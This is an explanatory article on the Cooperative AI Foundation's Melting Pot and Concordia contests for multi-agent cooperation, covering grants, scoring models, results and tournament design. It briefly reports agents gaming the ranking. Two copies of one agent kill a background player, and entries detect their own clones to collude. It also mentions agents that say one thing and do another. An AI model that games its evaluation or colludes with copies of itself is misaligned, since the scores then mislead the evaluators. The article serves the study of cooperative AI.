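The Concordia Contest was the second competition on cooperation that the Cooperative AI Foundation helped to run at NeurIPS. The first, in 2023, used Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's test suite for groups of reinforcement-learning agents. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported its results in *Melting Pot Contest* and announced a successor with language-model agents. They expected the lessons of 2023 to apply directly to the new contest.

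### The 2023 contest and its grant

The Cooperative AI Foundation supported the 2023 contest with a grant of $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. According to the Foundation's list of grants, 117 teams made 672 submissions and competed for $10,000 in prizes. The Foundation's page for entrants, *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023), also listed up to $50,000 in compute credits and $10,000 in travel grants. The Foundation advertised the same three sums for Concordia a year later.

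AIcrowd (2023), the company that hosted the contest, gave the same amounts, but its *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) list $20,000 for travel and compute combined. The rules also mention a MacBook Pro that was not among the prizes, so AIcrowd probably adapted them from another competition. The larger figure is more credible because Trivedi and colleagues repeat the $50,000 for compute in their report.

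Even if the grant covered all $70,000 of these awards, about $64,000 would have been left for other costs, presumably staff time and the new test scenarios. The Foundation has published no comparable figure for 2024.

### What went wrong in 2023

Contestants trained agents for four game worlds, including a Prisoner's Dilemma arena and a contest over territory. The organisers then tested the agents on 51 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar background players. They scaled the scores so that the worst existing baseline got 0 and the best got 1. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation scored above 1.

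The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of relying on learning, including code to find routes and to tell its own agents from strangers. Trivedi and colleagues found that the two leading teams excelled in some worlds and did very badly in others. Many high-scoring agents also left the background players worse off. In one video, two copies of the same agent kill the only background player and then share the territory. The ranking did not penalise this, because it counted only the returns of the submitted agents.

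Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they had not accounted for hand-written rules, and that ranking teams separately in each world would have stopped anyone from winning on a few strong results. They also recommended that future contests use several measures of social welfare, such as the effect on background players.

A later analysis raised a more basic doubt about whether the contest had rewarded cooperation. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used a statistical model to estimate each entry's separate abilities. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the cooperative skills it demanded, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. In the model, an entry's expected score in a scenario is

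$$\Lambda = \prod_j \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario demands skill } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability at skill $j$, and $\rho$ is its "base chance", or how well it does when a skill is not needed. Because the model multiplies the terms, strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, with seven possible skills and a base chance of 0.95, an entry would score about 0.70 in a scenario that required none of them. If the scenario required only reciprocity, and the entry's ability at that skill was 0.5, the score would fall to about 0.37.

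Tešić and colleagues found that high-scoring entries had much higher base chances, while some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. They think it plausible that the high-scoring entries gained much of their advantage where cooperation was not needed. The evidence is incomplete because some skills featured in only a few scenarios and the analysis kept only seven of the 16 labels. Still, three of the paper's five authors had organised or advised the contest, so they had little reason to exaggerate the contest's faults.

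### From reinforcement learning to language models

In their proposal for 2024, *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers said they wanted agents that could use natural language to cooperate despite competing interests, differing values and possible miscommunication. Melting Pot could not test this because its agents receive a small coloured image of their surroundings, choose a move and have to learn everything from rewards. A language model can already use concepts such as promises and strikes, so researchers can study how it negotiates without first training it to play.

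The change also made the winning method of 2023 much harder to repeat, because a programmer can write rules for a grid with a few possible moves but can hardly do so for an open-ended conversation with an unknown character. Other weaknesses remained, as the organisers still ranked entries by the submitted agents' own scores even though Trivedi and colleagues had recommended additional measures.

Some contestants again tried to exploit the presence of copies of their agents. The team behind Secret AIgent gave it a way to detect its clones so that they could cooperate, and the Sherlock team's agent switched strategy depending on whether it had likely allies. The two agents finished 20th and 23rd out of 26 in the main evaluation.

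The table compares the 2023 and 2024 contests. The 2023 figures come from Trivedi and colleagues and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and those for 2024 come from the Foundation's March 2025 account and the results paper.

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual participants | over 600 | 197 |
| Teams | 117 | no figure |
| Submissions | 672 | 878 attempts |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |
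| Held-out scenarios | 51 | 14 |
| Entries above the best baseline | 8 of 23 | 15 of 25 |

The second contest attracted about a third as many people but slightly more final entries. The submission figures are not strictly comparable, because "attempts" may include code that failed to run. The 2023 baselines included agents trained on the test scenarios, while the 2024 baselines were ready-made Concordia agents, so the last row does not show that contestants had improved.

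### Grants for measuring cooperation

The contests were a small part of the Foundation's spending on measuring cooperation. Three of its listed research grants, worth $1.09 million in total, had the same broad purpose.

| Researchers | University | Amount | Years | Work on measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | A benchmark for language models in conversation with people |
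| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Standard measures of how cooperative an agent is |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | Test environments for the emergence of cooperative norms |

Jaques and Levine planned to measure negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to model other agents. Their project includes human partners, whereas every character in the Concordia Contest was a program. Chakraborty and Wellman's project covers reinforcement-learning and language-model agents and evaluates them by outcomes, so an agent gets credit for skill at promoting others' welfare as well as for caring about it. Kleiman-Weiner's project uses shared-resource problems, including a simulation called GovSim, to study which norms self-interested agents develop and how communication helps sustain them.

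The Foundation later funded research into how the same abilities can cause harm. Its July 2025 list of new grants includes 639,830 Swedish kronor for Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to find practical ways of measuring AI systems' capacity for coercion. Another grant, of $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky at New York University, supports research on adapting quickly to new partners, the central problem in both contests.

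A research grant can fund one team to develop a measure over two years, while a contest brings in many teams, who quickly expose the loopholes in a measure, as the 2023 winner did.

### What the 2024 results showed

Smith and colleagues call the contest "a significant step toward rigorous evaluation" of how well language-model agents carry their social skills into new situations. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but an agent could also fall short of 1 because its partners refused to cooperate. The average approached 0.9 in one scenario but stayed below 0.5 in most.

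Smith and colleagues looked for the agents' weaknesses using the ability tags that the organisers had given each setting before the contest. They estimated that requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. They singled out persuasion and norm enforcement as weaknesses. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best agents from the organisers' "rational agent" baseline.

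These abilities are hard to isolate with only five settings. In the published list, only the pub setting is tagged for coordination and only the reality show for convention following, while every setting except haggling is tagged for persuasion. Unless the tags also varied between scenarios in the same setting, the agents' apparent weakness at coordination could be a weakness at something else the pub setting required. Similarly, the result for persuasion may largely reflect higher scores in haggling.

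Several agents did much worse in the final evaluation than in development. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may be due to overfitting, meaning that contestants tuned their agents to the published scenarios. The uncooperative background groups in the evaluation, or the mid-contest change of evaluation model, could also explain the drop.

The 14 held-out scenarios cover a narrow range of situations, all in text. All the scores come from agents running on Gemma 2, which Smith and colleagues often blame when agents make selfish choices or stray from their goals. Contestants often saw an agent say one thing and do another. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how well today's models would perform.

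### Fifteen agents or five

In March 2025, the Foundation reported that 15 submissions had performed better than its "highest baseline or preset agent". In December, Smith and colleagues reported that only five had done significantly better than the rational agent. The figures come from different calculations, so both can be correct.

The first matches the Elo ranking. The rational agent came 16th with a rating of 1477, so 15 submissions finished above it, however narrowly. On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated $D$ points above its opponent has an expected result of

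$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where 1 is a certain win and 0.5 means the two are equal. The agent in 15th place had a rating of 1480, and a lead of three points gives an expected result of 0.504, hardly better than a coin toss. Megamind, in first place, led the rational agent by 111 points, which gives about 0.65. Under the three voting methods that Smith and colleagues also tried, 13 or 14 submissions finished ahead of the rational agent.

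The second figure comes from a regression, which estimates each agent's advantage and how uncertain it is. In simplified form,

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mu_{ij}) = \alpha_j + \beta_i$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the expected score of agent $i$ in scenario $j$, $\alpha_j$ allows for some scenarios being easier than others, and $\beta_i$ is the agent's advantage over the rational agent. The logit function stretches scores between 0 and 1 onto an unlimited scale. For five agents, the advantage was large and consistent enough to be statistically significant. The others performed about as well as the rational agent or significantly worse.

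Five is therefore the better figure for judging whether contestants had found improved designs, the contest's secondary aim. But a team's programming skill may have mattered as much as its agent's design. In the survey after the contest, self-reported experience with open-source code had a correlation of –0.95 with final rank, meaning that more experienced teams strongly tended to finish higher. For experience with machine learning, the correlation was only –0.10. These figures are rough because at most 20 teams answered, but they make it hard to credit the results to the designs alone.

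Most of the evidence on the primary aim, building a research community, is about attendance. In her summary of the Foundation's impact report, Tilli writes that 74% of those at the Foundation's 2024 summer school felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. She gives no such measure for the contest. The Foundation has not published how many contestants stayed in the field.

Emanuel Tewolde, whom Smith and colleagues credit as a contestant, later became one of the Foundation's doctoral fellows. But Tewolde has also worked with Vincent Conitzer, whose laboratory has had a Foundation grant since 2021, so the contest may not have been what led Tewolde to the Foundation.

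### The problem with ranked tournaments

In July 2026, the Foundation published *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, in which the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that a ranking can reward an entrant for harming its rivals. This bears on the design of the Foundation's own contests. Suppose one agent has 90 points and another has 95. If the first can give up one point to lower the second's score by ten, it takes the lead by 89 to 85, even though both agents have done worse.

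Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove this incentive, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. Organisers would have to pay people merely for entering, and an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling law. He instead proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Agents play only against agents from the other group, and the organisers rank each group separately. Agents are therefore never ranked against their opponents, so they gain nothing by hurting them.

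The disadvantage is that each agent meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 (Oesterheld writes 19) instead of 39. Outsiders might also combine the two rankings and declare an overall winner, which would bring back the incentive for spite. Oesterheld thinks spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where agents have few ways to harm others without losing many points themselves. It matters more in complex games and when there are few competitors, because with only two, any loss for one is a gain for the other.

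Oesterheld does not discuss the Concordia Contest but, judging by its rules, the problem could have arisen in the final. In the main evaluation, entries played against the organisers' background players, who were not competing for a place, so hurting them did not push a rival down the ranking. This stage already had the separation that Oesterheld recommends. In the final, the leading entries were ranked against the same agents they played. With only six agents, including the rational agent, each had a lot to gain from a rival's failure.

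This is an inference about incentives, and there is no evidence that a finalist acted out of spite. Contestants had to submit their agents before they knew who would reach the final, and a spiteful agent could have lost points before then. But at least one team described the setting as a "zero-sum competitive environment", one in which an agent can gain only what others lose.

Splitting the six finalists into two groups would have left each with just three opponents and produced two winners. Splitting all 25 entries would have given each 12 or 13 opponents but required many more simulations. Concordia scenarios often have more than two players, so either split would also have required keeping different entries from the same group out of the same game.

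### Benchmarks and funding after the contest

On 21 August 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced Google DeepMind's release of Concordia 2.0, a new version of the software used in the contest. The contest ran on version 1.8.9, which is still available, and the organisers released the contestants' agents with the results paper. Anyone can therefore repeat the tests with the original code.

*CoopEval*, a later paper by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares ways of changing a situation so that cooperation becomes the rational choice, whereas the contest kept the situations fixed and compared agents. In the paper's experiments, recent language models consistently chose not to cooperate in one-off dilemmas, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The study tests four remedies: repeating the game, giving agents reputations, letting them delegate the decision to a mediator, and letting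 them sign contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best with capable models.

A small example shows why a contract can help. Suppose two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose they sign a contract under which a defector must give the other agent 3 points. If the other agent cooperates, an agent now gets 3 points by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each agent now does better by cooperating in both cases, without having to trust the other.

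*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which Tewolde published on the Foundation's site in September 2026, presents *CoopEval* as the start of a wider research programme. The Foundation's known role in it is supporting Tewolde as a doctoral fellow.

The largest new source of money is the $10 million call for research that the Foundation launched in June 2026 with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government research funder ARIA. Google's charitable arm also supports it. The Foundation lists "sandboxes and testbeds" first among four priorities. These are realistic, reproducible environments for testing groups of agents, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated organisations. The other priorities are the behaviour of agent networks, the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments, and methods of monitoring and control.

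Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the call as a step beyond the past decade's focus on individual models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out terms very different from those of a contest. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, and the funders judge proposals instead of finished agents. Projects last one or two years and can receive up to $1 million. Independent researchers may apply if a nonprofit organisation administers the money. The funders expected to announce their decisions in autumn 2026.

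The Foundation does not appear to have held another contest after Concordia. Its blog posts up to 9 September 2026 include no announcement or results of one. This is reasonable evidence that there was no contest in 2025, since results would probably have appeared by then. It is weaker evidence for 2026, because the posts do not include an announcement of the Concordia Contest's launch either, only the report that followed it.
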